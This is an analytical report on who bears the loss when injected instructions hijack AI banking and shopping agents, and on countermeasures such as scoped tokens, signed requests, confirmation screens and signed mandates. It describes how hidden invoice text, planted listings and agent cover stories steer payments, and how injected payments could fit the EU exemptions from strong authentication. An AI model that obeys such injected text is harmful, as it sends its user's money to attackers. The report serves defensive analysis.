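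The UK also requires banks to reimburse many customers whom criminals have tricked into *authorising* a payment. The scheme covers consumer payments in sterling, within the UK, through Faster Payments and CHAPS (The Fine Print, *FCA Warns Payment Service Providers To Control Other Types Of APP Fraud*, 2024). It appears undecided whether it also covers a customer whose assistant was tricked. Freshfields (2026) finds no guidance on who is liable when an agent exceeds its limits or processes a fraudulent payment, and suggests that the approach to these scams might apply by analogy.

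Without such an analogy, a customer could be left with neither kind of protection. Her bank could refuse to refund the payment as unauthorised by saying that the assistant acted for her, and then refuse scam reimbursement by saying that nobody deceived her. These positions are hard to reconcile, because if the assistant acts for the customer when it orders a payment, deceiving the assistant should count as deceiving her. That seems fair, but the scheme would have to allow this reading, and a bank could object that it never agreed to insure another company's software.

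Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) reports that the UK government consulted in July on the existing rules on authentication, consent and liability. In October, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) announced plans for a framework on AI agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026).

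The FCA followed this with guidance in November, which Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*. The FCA asks firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an AI agent at all, and what liabilities they would take on by doing so. Firms should also work out how to tell that they are dealing with an agent and what the customer has consented to. A regulated firm remains responsible for compliance whether it built the AI system or bought it, so Ana's bank would find it hard to shift regulatory blame to its model supplier, but this does not determine whether Ana authorised a particular transfer.

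Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, has said that two of the biggest issues are consent to multiple transactions and liability for erroneous or fraudulent ones. Pinsent Masons quotes her as saying that having a human in the loop for every agent action is unlikely to be realistic. If she is right, regulators cannot resolve these issues simply by requiring customers to approve each payment.

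### Card-network rules for agents

Visa and Mastercard have recently issued rules or guidance on agent payments, according to Goodwin. Visa requires companies that let users place orders through AI agents to register with the network, verify and authenticate the user's instruction, enforce transaction controls that match what the user delegated, and record the details. If Ana had limited her agent to running shoes under €120, a €480 charge should therefore fail, but a steered purchase within her limit could still go through.

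These duties mainly concern prevention and evidence, and do not by themselves determine who bears the loss when a cardholder disputes an injected purchase. Goodwin expects compliance to protect companies from network penalties, but a customer could still sue the agent's provider for breach of contract or for exceeding its authority. Large merchants may be able to shift their losses to that provider by contract, but a small shop probably could not.

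The card issuer may also lack the provider's records. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) reports that panellists at an industry conference in November discussed how banks, which may see only what an agent spent, could verify what the shopper had delegated. EMVCo, the card industry's technical standards body, is developing a way for participants in a card payment to obtain information about what the consumer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). Signed mandates are one possible form of such evidence.

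### She supplied the access, but did she consent?

The bank's best argument is that the customer chose the assistant, gave it access to her money and decided which documents it would read. When the assistant is not the bank's own, the bank can neither see the conversation nor correct the software. If it had to refund every payment a customer blamed on an injection, it would be insuring products it did not choose, and some customers would stage injections to get their money back. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) records a related concern that regulators, unable to reach the technology companies, will put the burden on banks.

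This argument is strong when a customer gave her login to an outside assistant in breach of clear and reasonable terms. It is much weaker for Ana, whose bank chose the model, gave it a transfer tool, let it read strangers' payment references and did not ask her to confirm the payments. The bank could have prevented both losses more easily than she could.

The customer's best argument is that giving access to an account is different from consenting to a payment. Ana let the assistant use her account to carry out her requests, and she never asked it to pay the attacker. Her argument is strongest under PSD2, which treats a payment as authorised only if the payer consented to it. Regulation E gives more weight to her decision to provide access, and under Article 4A a business can be bound by a payment order it never consented to.

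Her argument gets weaker as her instructions get broader. If she told the assistant to "handle my bills", the bank could say that she had consented to a series of payments and that paying a convincing fake bill was one of them. A stated limit would make some disputes easier to resolve. The Clifford Chance roundtable discussed an agent that finds a product for £202 when the customer has set a maximum of £200. The extra £2 is outside that customer's instruction, even if the purchase is sensible.

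No consumer group seems to have published a position on injected payments. Participants at the roundtable disagreed about how new the problem is, and several saw it as a development of older disputes about people and software acting for others. They noted that the law recognises no framework for delegating payment authority to an AI agent that is not a legal person. They expected litigation soon, including over agents that run up large costs while doing what the user asked.

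## Giving the agent its own identity and limited access

If an American customer gives her banking password to an outside assistant and a stranger's text leads it to pay the wrong person, she may bear the loss. Her bank may not know that the assistant sent the order. She could instead give the assistant its own credential, which the bank can recognise, restrict and cancel without affecting her login.

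### A token for the agent

Many such credentials build on OAuth, a standard that people use to connect an app to an account without handing over a password. As *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes it, the account holder approves the connection, and an authorisation server issues the app a token that records this consent, what the app may do (its *scope*) and how long the permission lasts. The app presents the token with its requests. If the scope covers only reading transactions, the bank's server will reject a request to transfer money.

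Developers sometimes let an agent reuse the customer's token, which *AI Identity* (2026) calls impersonation because the service can then identify only the customer. To get an "on-behalf-of" token instead, the agent sends the authorisation server its own credential along with the customer's token. The new token lists the customer in one field and the agent in another, so the bank can tell that a request comes from a particular agent acting for Ana, and can block that agent without locking Ana out.

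*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, an identity standards body, recommends replacing impersonation with this kind of delegation. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes that the customer also sign the delegation. The signed token would refer to both the customer's and the agent's identities and state the agent's limits and when they expire. It would be good evidence of what Ana allowed the agent to do in general, but not of whether she wanted a particular payment.

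Another option is a token vault, which keeps the real credential away from the agent. The agent holds only a reference to the credential, and the vault either makes the request itself or issues a short-lived token for that one request. An attacker who gets the model to reveal what it holds gains nothing usable. But in Ana's two cases the attacker didn't need her credentials, because the assistant made the payment.

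### What a signed web request covers

Tokens work well when the agent's developer has connected the agent to a bank in advance, but a shopping agent may visit thousands of shops with which it has no such connection. Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard for these visits, uses digital signatures. The agent's operator keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key at a web address. The agent signs each request with the private key, and the site checks the signature with the public key, which can verify signatures but not create them.

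Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, require the signature to cover the site's name or the full address of the page, the signature's start and expiry times, a key identifier, and a protocol label. The signature does not have to cover the request body, where a web form usually puts the payee and the amount. An agent can add a hash of the body, but the draft makes this optional because most automated traffic only fetches pages. If a signature covers just the site's name, anyone who copies it can attach it to a different request to the same site until it expires. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours.

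Card networks have added stricter rules. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025) is meant to help a shop determine whether it recognises the agent, and whether the agent represents an authenticated user and has valid instructions to buy. *Securing agentic commerce*, by Lohe and Allen, explains how this protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay use Web Bot Auth. The agent's developer registers with the card network, which lists the agent's public key in a directory. Each signature includes a tag showing whether the agent is browsing or paying, and a nonce, which the agent may use only once.

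The shop can let a company that handles its web traffic, such as Cloudflare, where Lohe and Allen work, check the signature. Cloudflare looks up the key, checks that the signature is current and the nonce is new, and reads the tag. It then rebuilds the signed text from the request and verifies the signature against it. Because the nonce works only once, a copied signature fails. In Lohe and Allen's example of a browsing request, the signature covers the site and page and expires after an hour.

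Visa says the agent's message includes "agent intent", meaning that a trusted agent intends to look up or buy a specific product. This differs from the customer's intent. If a planted product listing steers Ana's agent to a particular seller of running shoes, the agent will sign a request with the paying tag, and the shop will correctly conclude that a registered agent intends to buy those shoes. Meunier and Major claim less for their own protocol, which defines no form of delegation. They say a valid signature does not show the site whether the agent is benign or the request is authorised.

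### Ana's payments from a recognised agent

Suppose Ana uses an outside assistant with its own token, which allows it to read her transactions and make transfers. In the strongest version of this design, the assistant signs every order in full, including the payee and the amount. After reading the doctored invoice, it signs and sends an order to pay the attacker's account. The bank recognises the assistant, finds Ana's consent on file and confirms that the token allows transfers, so it sends €480 to the attacker.

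A full signature would reveal any change to the order on its way to the bank, but the order already contained the attacker's number when the software signed it. UCP's *Message Signatures*, part of a specification for online commerce, lists the threats that its signatures address: impersonation, tampering in transit, replay, and reuse of a signed message at the wrong address or with the wrong method. It does not list injected instructions. The designers of a scheme that ties a signed mandate to a single use also left injected instructions as an open challenge, according to *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026).

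If the agent has its own identity, the bank knows that a model may have chosen the payee, which it could not know if the agent used Ana's login. The bank could then hold the agent's payments to new payees for a day while letting Ana's own go through at once. This hold would also delay the agent's payment of a genuine invoice from a plumber it hasn't paid before.

A read-only token would stop the unrequested payment, just as withholding the transfer tool would. Choosing the scope for each task is the hard part. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that this choice may depend on a model. If the model can request a wider token after reading the stranger's payment reference, the injected text may tell it to do so. It would be safer for Ana or ordinary software to fix the scope before the model reads anything from outside.

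The survey also describes Bounded Agents, a system that tracks an agent's session and rejects forbidden combinations of actions. A bank could use such a rule to block transfers once an agent has read payment references written by strangers. But if the rule covered all outside text, the agent could never read an invoice and then pay it.

### Limits that reduce the loss

Some limits reduce the damage even when nobody detects the injection. The bank's server or other ordinary software has to enforce them, because an injection could override a limit written only in the model's instructions.

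Robinhood's agent accounts combine several of these limits. According to American Banker, the agent uses an account separate from the customer's other money, and the customer can set firm caps on its spending and turn it off with a single tap. A customer who puts $300 in such an account, with no borrowing and no automatic top-up, can lose at most $300 through it. An injection could still make her lose that money without transferring it to a thief, for example by getting a trading agent to buy a worthless share. Athinathan, the Cognizant consultant, praised these measures but said regulators still had to agree on who is responsible when an agent enables fraud or fails.

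For a payment agent without credit, the most an attacker can take is

maximum loss = the smaller of (money the agent can reach, what remains of its total spending limit).

A limit on each payment does not limit the total. If Ana allows up to €200 per payment with no overall cap, an attacker can request three payments of €160. A monthly cap of €500 would allow those three payments but block a fourth. The cap also has to cover her real bills, and one high enough for the assistant to pay €900 in rent would also allow a €480 theft.

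| Limit | Effect on the attacker's €480 payment | Cost to Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | Stops it | The assistant cannot pay anything |
| Separate account with €300 in it | Stops it, but leaves €300 exposed | A genuine €480 invoice also fails until she adds money |
| Cap of €200 per payment | Stops it, but allows smaller payments | She pays larger bills herself |
| Fixed list of payees | Stops it if the attacker's account is not on the list | She must approve each new payee |
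| Cut-off switch | Stops only later payments | She has to notice the first one |

The payee list comes closest to recording what Ana wants, because she chooses who can receive her money. It protects her only if the assistant cannot change it. Otherwise the attacker could tell the assistant to add a payee and then pay it. Ana would therefore have to add the plumber herself. If she copied the number visible on the doctored PDF, it would be the right one, because the attacker's number was hidden. In ordinary invoice fraud the false number is visible, so she might add the criminal to her list.

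Read-only access prevents the agent from making a transfer, but the agent still reads text written by strangers. It could show Ana a phishing message, as bunq's assistant did in the researchers' demonstration. If it also has a stored card for a shop, an instruction it reads in her bank account could lead it to spend money at the shop, where the bank's read-only rule does not apply.

The same problem arises at the bank if Ana gives the assistant her password as well as a limited token. South warns that when agents operate a browser, they bypass the controls banks place on direct software connections. The assistant could log in to the website as Ana, and the token's limits would not apply there.

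### What banks did in autumn 2026

On 22 September 2026, NatWest, Bank of America, ING, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB set out their concerns about shopping agents in a joint report, according to a Reuters account in the Express Tribune, *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026). The banks said their customers were keen on the technology, but that it was moving faster than industry standards and consumer protections. They warned that agents might ask for card details and type them into websites, or steer customers towards payment methods with weaker protection. They planned to propose that companies disclose when an agent is involved in a transaction, which would make agents easier to recognise, and that consumers and merchants remain free to choose which AI shopping services they use.

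In October, American banks besides Morgan Stanley restricted agents' access to accounts. According to *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026), Citi does not let outside agents log in or make transactions on its digital banking platforms, but customers can still give certain data-sharing companies read-only access. Bank of America is limiting agents' access to deposits while it works out who is liable for payments that agents authorise. It also wants a human to approve money leaving an account.

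Mills reports that most banks already allow read-only access for agents or are moving towards it, much as they do for budgeting apps such as Quicken. A Chase spokesperson told Mills that customers should not give their usernames and passwords to anyone, and Collins (2026), in *Bank of America tells customers to stop sharing banking passwords*, reports a similar warning about AI agents. This is good advice because an agent with a customer's password can do nearly everything the customer can do online, and the bank has no separate identity to restrict.

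However, a ban on agents is hard to enforce. Many banks cannot tell whether a customer directed the activity in an account, and signed requests identify only the agents whose developers choose to sign them. The easiest agents to block are therefore those that identify themselves. If a bank blocks them and offers no alternative, some customers will presumably go back to sharing passwords, which gives the bank less control than a limited token would.

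### The case against blocking

Customers seem to want agents. Hedges, in *Who Does the Agent Work For?*, cites research in which 57% of bank customers worldwide would consider using an outside AI agent for their finances if their bank did not offer one. Visa's *Earning consumer trust in the age of agentic commerce* (2025) reports that about one in three consumers in the US, Australia and New Zealand expected to use AI shopping assistants regularly. Survey respondents commit to nothing by saying they would consider an agent, and Visa wants agents to use its cards. Still, bank executives told Mills that they too expect customers to want these tools and that they need to find a middle ground.

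Banks also have a financial reason to keep agents out. Albu reports that US lenders have told regulators agents could move idle deposits into products that pay more interest. Hedges, a former chief data officer at Visa, estimates that about $23 trillion in retail deposits and investments could be at stake. He describes an analyst's prediction that customers will have agents move spare cash between banks for a gain of 0.05 to 0.1 percentage points. That is only $5 to $10 a year on $10,000, but some customers could gain much more because many accounts pay far less than the best available rate.

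The security problem is real despite this motive, but the motive is a reason to check whether a restriction fits the risk. An agent that moves savings between Ana's own accounts needs only a short, fixed list of those accounts as payees. If she sets the list and the agent cannot change it, a stranger's instruction cannot send the money to an attacker. The security argument for a ban is therefore weakest for this use, which is also the one that most threatens banks' deposits. The argument is much stronger for an agent that pays whoever is named on an invoice.

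In the EU, PSD2 entitles people with online payment accounts to use licensed payment initiation companies, so a bank cannot refuse every outside service that places payment orders. In the US, section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act gives consumers a right to their own financial data. Hedges counts banks' lobbying and litigation over the section 1033 rule among their efforts to hold on to customer data. He proposes that banks let customers decide which data goes to which AI service. Read-only access would meet much of the demand for this kind of sharing, but a right to see account data does not obviously include a right to have software make payments.

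The banks' best reply is that they may be liable for refunding payments made by an agent they did not choose. If so, it is reasonable for them to restrict transfers until the parties agree who pays for mistakes and attacks. That argument supports refusing shared passwords now and offering limited tokens later. Ward, the Truist executive, pointed to the treasury software that companies use, which can already move money over a direct link to the bank, within limits and with its actions on record. Ward expects consumer agents to need the same kind of permissions, with limits set by the bank.

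ING, one of the six banks behind the September report, has tried an agent purchase. ING's *AI can now shop for you if you let it* describes how a customer told an assistant what kind of concert they wanted, on which dates and at what price. The assistant suggested tickets and paid only after the customer had picked an option and approved the purchase.

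## Asking the customer to confirm each payment

In ING's trial, the customer saw the tickets and the price before the assistant paid. A bank can require the same kind of approval for every transfer an assistant creates. Ana's bank does not, so both of her €480 payments went out without confirmation. Whether a confirmation would have stopped them depends on what the bank would have asked her to approve and whether she could have told that something was wrong.

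### Why a second login check is not enough

Many apps ask for another fingerprint or code before a risky action. This step-up authentication works well against a thief who picks up an unlocked phone, but a prompt that reads only "Confirm it's you" repeats the identity check from login. Suppose Ana asks for a summary of her spending and the app then asks for her fingerprint. She may give it because she thinks the bank is being careful about showing her transactions. The bank has then confirmed her identity again, but it still doesn't know whether she wants to pay anyone.

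Banks faced this problem years ago with malware. In a man-in-the-browser attack, malware on the customer's computer waits for the customer to log in and make a transfer, then changes the amount or account number before the order reaches the bank. Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang (2010), in *Display Security for Online Transactions*, point out that such software can also change what the computer displays, so the customer may see the payee they typed while the bank receives a different one. A stronger login would not prevent this, because the customer really did log in.

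German banks had always required a separate code for each transfer, according to Haupert's (2019) doctoral thesis on mobile banking security, *Sicherheit mobiler Bankgeschäfte zwischen Innovation und Regulierung*. However, some banks used codes from a printed list, which worked for any transfer, so malware could take the code a customer typed to pay a plumber and use it to pay a criminal.

The remedy was transaction signing, in which the customer approves one specific payment. In the text-message version that Alzomai and colleagues describe, the bank texts the customer a code along with the amount and account number from the payment request it received. The customer compares these details with the intended payment and types the code into the computer only if they match. The text travels over the mobile network, so malware on the computer cannot alter it.

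Like this malware, an injected assistant sends an unwanted order through a genuine session. But the malware's victim typed in the right account number and can compare it with the one in the text. Ana never chose an account number, so she can't check the one in the text from memory.

### A code for one amount and one payee

EU law made transaction signing a general requirement, called dynamic linking. Article 97(2) of PSD2 requires strong customer authentication for remote electronic payments to include elements that tie the payment to a specific amount and payee (quoted by the testing company UL, 2019). Article 5 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) gives the details.

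If Ana's bank applied these rules to her invoice payment, the assistant would create an order for €480 to a specific account, and the bank would send those details to her phone, where her app would display them. If she approved, the phone would produce a code that the bank would accept only once and only for that amount and payee. The bank must also protect the displayed details from tampering. The European Commission did not prescribe a technology, so the code can be a one-time password or a digital signature.

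Article 5 requires the bank to make the customer aware of the payee, but does not specify whether that means a name, an account number or both. It also refers to the payee that the customer agreed to "when initiating the transaction", which implies that the customer had already chosen one. When an assistant prepares the payment, Ana may see the payee for the first time on the confirmation screen. The code then shows that nobody changed the payment after she approved it, but the attacker's account number was already in the order by then.

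One code can also cover a batch of payments, provided it is specific to the total and to the payees. This would be convenient for a customer who pays a dozen bills together, but the customer could more easily miss an attacker's payment in a list that long.

For online shopping, a newer version uses passkeys, which are cryptographic keys that a customer unlocks with a fingerprint, face or PIN. W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation* (2026), a draft web standard, describes how it works. At checkout, the bank gives the shop a random value and the identifier of the customer's passkey. At the shop's request, the browser opens a payment window that displays the payee and the total. If the customer agrees, they unlock the passkey, which signs the payee, the total and the random value. The shop passes the signature to the bank, which checks it before approving the charge.

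Neither a malicious website nor malicious code running on a trusted site can skip this window. That is an advantage over a confirmation page within the site, which the code that Positive Security got to run in its bank's website could presumably have rewritten, much as browser malware does. The draft also provides for an extra key that stays on one device, because customers can copy passkeys between devices and some regulators want proof that the customer has a particular device. 3-D Secure, the card industry's system for authenticating online payments, has supported the method since version 2.3.1, according to a company quoted in a W3C announcement.

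The draft's sample request includes the payee, the card and the total, but not the goods. Ana would therefore see a shop's name and a price under €120 for the steered purchase, and both fit what she asked for.

### Payments that need no confirmation

The EU rules let banks skip strong authentication for several kinds of payment. An attacker who knows these exemptions can design an injected payment to fit one of them.

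| Exemption | When it applies | How an injected payment might qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Small sum | The payment is €30 or less, and earlier payments since the last strong authentication come to at most €100 or number at most five | The attacker asks for several small payments |
| Trusted payee | The customer has put the payee on a list, using strong authentication | The attacker has an account with a company on the list, such as a marketplace, and directs the money there |
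| Repeat payment | The payee and amount match a series that the customer authenticated when it began | The customer approves the first payment by mistake |
| Own accounts | The customer holds both accounts at the same bank | The assistant moves savings into the account it can spend from |
| Low risk | The bank's fraud rate and the amount are within set limits, and the bank finds nothing unusual | The order comes from the customer's usual phone and location |

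The small-sum limit counts only *previous* payments. Read literally, it allows four payments of €30 if the bank tracks the total and six if it tracks the number, so an attacker could take €120 or €180 before Ana had to approve anything. The count restarts whenever the bank applies strong authentication.

The low-risk exemption is most likely to cover a larger theft. It requires the bank to look for malware, strange locations, unusual devices and abnormal spending. An injected payment may show none of these signs, although a bank could treat an assistant's first payment to a new payee as abnormal.

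Shops have less room to avoid authentication by presenting an agent's purchase as merchant-initiated. Berryman reads the Council's position on the new EU regulation as allowing this only when the customer has given the shop itself a standing mandate. If the customer sets up that mandate remotely and a payment provider takes part, the customer would have to use strong authentication.

All the exemptions in the table are optional for the bank. It could keep them for transfers Ana types in herself and require confirmation for anything an assistant creates. But it could not apply that rule to an outside assistant it failed to recognise.

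### When an approval is evidence of intent

A valid session does not help the bank decide whether Ana wanted a payment, because it is equally likely either way. An approval helps to the extent that customers approve payments they want more often than injected ones:

strength of the evidence = P(customer approves | payment wanted) ÷ P(customer approves | payment injected).

If this ratio is 1, the approval is worth no more than the session. Three mistakes in design can push it towards 1.

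One mistake is to let the model write the summary that the customer approves. After reading Ana's doctored invoice, an assistant might ask, "Shall I pay the plumber's €480 invoice?" She would say yes, just as she would if the invoice were genuine. The screen should instead come from ordinary code that copies the payee and amount from the actual order. Google's payment protocol calls a screen run by ordinary code a trusted surface. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) recommends taking these details from a trusted record of the agent's actions, and checking again if they change after the review.

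Another mistake is to request approval through a channel the assistant can operate. If a bank texts or emails a code, an assistant with access to those messages can read the code and type it in, so the bank can receive an approval even if the customer never saw the payment. Akoya's *Your customers' AI agents are coming* (2026) warns banks about this. Akoya has a commercial interest because it sells a safer way to connect agents to accounts, but the weakness is clear regardless. People have ordinary reasons to give an assistant access to their email, such as finding invoices, and many have their phone's texts copied to the laptop where the assistant works.

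A fingerprint is harder for software to supply than a tap, and approving the payment on a separate device is safer still. EU rules allow a customer to order and approve a payment on the same phone, but the bank must limit the damage if someone compromises that phone, for example by running ordering and approval in separate secure environments. Haupert found that using one device let an attacker manipulate a customer's transfer in real time, and that commercial products for hardening banking apps could not remove the underlying weakness. An assistant that controls the whole phone might be able to tap "approve" itself if the app does not also require a fingerprint, whereas one confined to a chat window inside the bank's app could not.

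The remaining mistake is to show the customer accurate details that the customer has no way to judge.

### What Ana would see

Suppose Ana's bank now displays the payee, account number and amount of every transfer, and requires a fingerprint. She asks for her spending summary, and the app prompts her to approve a payment of €480 to a stranger. She has not requested a payment, so she will probably be surprised and refuse.

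The injected text might have the assistant tell her that the bank needs her approval before it can prepare the summary. Hossen's agents often passed an attacker's request on to the user as a recommended next step, so a bank should expect some persuasion in the chat. The bank should therefore state on the screen, in its own words, that approving will send €480 out of her account.

The redirected payment is much harder to catch. Ana asked to pay a €480 invoice, and the screen shows €480 and an account number of about twenty characters. She has never paid this plumber before, so she cannot tell by looking that the number is wrong. The attacker's number appears only in the PDF's hidden text. She could therefore discover the fraud by comparing the visible number in the PDF with the one on the screen, but that is the chore she gave to the assistant. If the attacker had changed the visible number,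 even comparing them would not reveal the fraud.

A payee-name check gives the customer something easier to judge. Her bank sends the name and account number from the payment order to the bank that holds the receiving account, which replies that they match, nearly match or do not match. If they nearly match, it also supplies the account holder's real name. Euro-area banks have had to offer this check for euro transfers since October 2025, and large British banks began using a similar one in 2020.

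The check reports a mismatch only if the order still gives the plumber's name. If the hidden text also changed the name, the check finds a match, but Ana may see the new name on the screen and wonder why the money isn't going to her plumber.

The customer may also have an innocent explanation for a name mismatch, since plumbers trade under business names and sometimes take payment into personal accounts. Genuine payments can therefore produce mismatches too, and customers who see many of them will learn to click past them. For the unrequested payment, a match offers no protection, because the attacker can give the account holder's real name.

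Another approach is to have Ana enter some of the payment details herself. In *User-friendly Manual Transfer of Authenticated Online Banking Transaction Data*, Kiljan, Vranken and van Eekelen (2016) object that ordinary confirmation makes customers process the same information twice. They study a scheme in which the customer enters the critical details instead of checking them afterwards. Ana's bank could adapt this by asking her to type the last four digits of the account number visible on the invoice. The bank would then find that her digits did not match the payment order. An attacker's account number would have the same last four digits only about once in 10,000 times, unless the attacker opened accounts until one matched.

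Software could do the comparison for her. Alzomai and colleagues proposed that the customer photograph the payment details on her computer screen with a phone, which would compare them with the bank's text message. In their trial, the software read the text correctly in 49 of 60 photographs, and today's phones would surely do better. A bank could apply the same method to a picture of the invoice, which would not show the hidden text. Neither this method nor the four digits would catch a false number printed visibly on the invoice.

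### How carefully people check

The closest experiment to Ana's invoice is in Haupert and Gabert's *Where to Look for What You See Is What You Sign?* (2019). They asked 100 online banking customers to pay two invoices by transfer, using the confirmation method they used with their own bank. During the second payment, the researchers secretly replaced the payee's account number and displayed the false number on the confirmation page. Most participants did not verify the payment. Many of those who did check compared the number on their confirmation device with the false one on the page instead of the correct one on the invoice.

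These customers had typed the right number themselves a moment earlier, which Ana would not have done. Participants with technical backgrounds did better, but a bank has to protect its other customers too. Haupert partly blames the banks, which sometimes give customers misleading information about what to check.

Checking is difficult even for people who try. In an earlier experiment with text-message codes, Alzomai and colleagues found that 21% of users failed to notice when half the digits of the destination account had changed. When only one digit in eight differed, 61% of the attacks succeeded. International account numbers are longer and harder to compare. Ana's attacker has an unrelated account number, so most of its digits will probably differ from the plumber's. The 21% figure is therefore more relevant to her, but only if she compares the numbers at all.

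People may be less suspicious of an assistant than of a web page. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 participants realistic tasks to do with an AI agent, such as choosing a job candidate, without presenting them as a security test. The researchers had compromised the agent, for instance by hiding a note in a CV. Only 8.6% of participants perceived the attack, and only 2.7% identified it correctly, although 75.3% had said they were confident of spotting AI risks. Most of these tasks did not involve money, and a €480 payment screen is a stronger hint that something is wrong than a slanted recommendation, so the study is better evidence about whether a customer would question an assistant's cover story than about whether she would approve a surprise payment.

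Hossain and colleagues tested approval screens. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but an injected note leads the agent to include raw invoice data in the file. When the agent asks for approval to send it, the recipient and file name look fine. Ana's redirected payment poses the same difficulty, because the problem is how the assistant got the account number.

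The researchers assigned each of 80 unpaid volunteers to one of four screens. Each person judged six legitimate requests and six that broke the user's instructions, for a total of 960 decisions.

| What the screen displayed | Bad requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
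| Those details, the user's instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information clearly helped, but it is less certain that arranging it better did. After adjustment, the better arrangement reduced bad approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the plausible range ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. For violations that depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 bad requests with either screen.

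The table also shows roughly how strong an approval is as evidence of intent. With the short description, people approved legitimate requests 1.7 times as often as bad ones, and with the best screen 3.6 times as often. If a bank investigating a disputed payment started out thinking it equally likely that the customer had or hadn't wanted it, an approval on the best screen would raise the chance that she had to 78%. That is useful evidence, but weaker than a bank might suggest when arguing that she consented.

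Real customers could do better than these volunteers because they know their own affairs, but they could also do much worse. The volunteers knew they were there to review requests, and half of those requests were bad. A bank customer might approve thousands of genuine payments before seeing an injected one.

Frequent prompts can lead people to stop reviewing what an agent does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents causing trouble with files and finds that user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had switched on automatic approval, accepting the risk because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear. These are all reports of failures, so they do not show how often prompts prevented one. Still, if a bank asked Ana to confirm every €3 coffee, she would learn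 to approve payments without reading the prompts.

### What the interruptions cost

The cost of confirmation is mostly customers' time. Assume again that 1 in 10,000 agent payments is injected, with €480 at stake each time, and that customers perform as well as the volunteers who had the best screen. In 10,000 payments, they would spend about 92 hours on approvals. This would prevent an average loss of

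(1 − 0.242) × €480 ≈ €364,

or about €4 for each hour of customers' attention. Few people would accept that wage.

The bank could instead ask only about new payees. If one in ten genuine payments and all the injected ones again go to new payees, customers would get about 1,000 prompts and spend around 9 hours on them. The bank would prevent the same loss, saving about €39 per hour of customers' time. With fewer prompts, people might also read each one more carefully. In the EU, Ana could set this up herself by adding the companies she pays regularly to her bank's list of trusted payees.

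Both figures leave out some benefits. A confirmation can also catch a model's own mistakes, such as sending Ana's sister €480 instead of €48, and Ana would have a good chance of noticing because she knows the right amount. Attackers may give up on a bank where few injected payments get through. But asking only about new payees would miss the mistake with her sister, whom Ana has presumably paid before. The bank could add a prompt for unusually large amounts, though this would interrupt customers slightly more often.

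Li and colleagues conclude that an effective warning should interrupt the user and make the facts easy to verify. A name check and a few digits from the invoice come close to that for a single payment, but they do not suit a customer like Ana, who told her assistant to handle her bills and went on holiday. If she has to find the plumber's invoice to confirm a payment, she is doing the work she delegated. If she approves each payment without looking, her fingerprint gives the bank very little evidence of what she intended.

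## Signed mandates that state what the customer authorised

Ana could sign a set of limits before her holiday instead of approving every payment. Shops and card companies could then check each of her assistant's purchases against those limits. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a signed record of limits is an open mandate, and a signed record of one final transaction is a closed mandate.

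Version 0.2 of AP2, apparently the latest, came out in April 2026. Google also gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry association that promotes passkeys. Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* says the move is meant to keep AP2 independent of any one company's platform.

### Roles and mandates in AP2

AP2 divides a purchase among five roles: the shopping agent; the credential provider, which supplies the means of payment; the merchant; the merchant payment processor, which handles the payment for the merchant; and the trusted surface, where the customer sees and approves a mandate. One company can take several roles, so the company behind Ana's shopping agent could also supply the trusted surface in the same app.

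A *checkout mandate* covers what the customer is buying and goes to the merchant. A *payment mandate* covers the amount, the payee and the card, and goes to the companies that handle the payment. The card company therefore does not need to see what the customer is buying, and the merchant does not need to see the customer's overall budget.

If Ana is present, the agent fills a basket and the merchant signs its contents. The trusted surface shows her the basket and the payment. When she approves with a fingerprint, it creates two closed mandates. According to AP2's documentation, an ordinary online checkout could often do the same job, because Ana sees the final purchase either way.

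Mandates are more useful when Ana is absent. Before leaving, she approves an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate, which both contain the agent's public key. When the agent later finds a purchase that fits them, it writes the closed mandates and signs them with its private key. A thief who copied Ana's open mandates could not use them without the agent's private key.

| Who checks | What they receive | What they must verify |
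|---|---|---|
| Merchant | Checkout mandate | The signatures are valid, the mandate matches the basket the merchant signed, and the basket is within the customer's limits |
| Credential provider, and the card network if it takes part | Payment mandate | The signatures are valid, and the payment is within the customer's limits |
| Merchant payment processor | Payment credential from the merchant | The credential is for this checkout |

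All these checks must run in ordinary code, even if a company uses a language model for other parts of its role. A company that does not recognise one of the limits must treat that limit as failed. A merchant that is unsure what Ana wants can also bring her back to approve the final purchase.

### How hashes bind a mandate to a basket

In both modes, the two closed mandates contain a hash of the signed basket:

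hash in checkout mandate = hash in payment mandate = hash(basket signed by the merchant).

If a shop signs a basket at €110 and then raises the price to €115, the new basket has a different hash and Ana's mandates no longer match it. The merchant's signature must also include a random element. Without one, a card company that knew the shop's product range could hash every likely basket until it found the one Ana bought.

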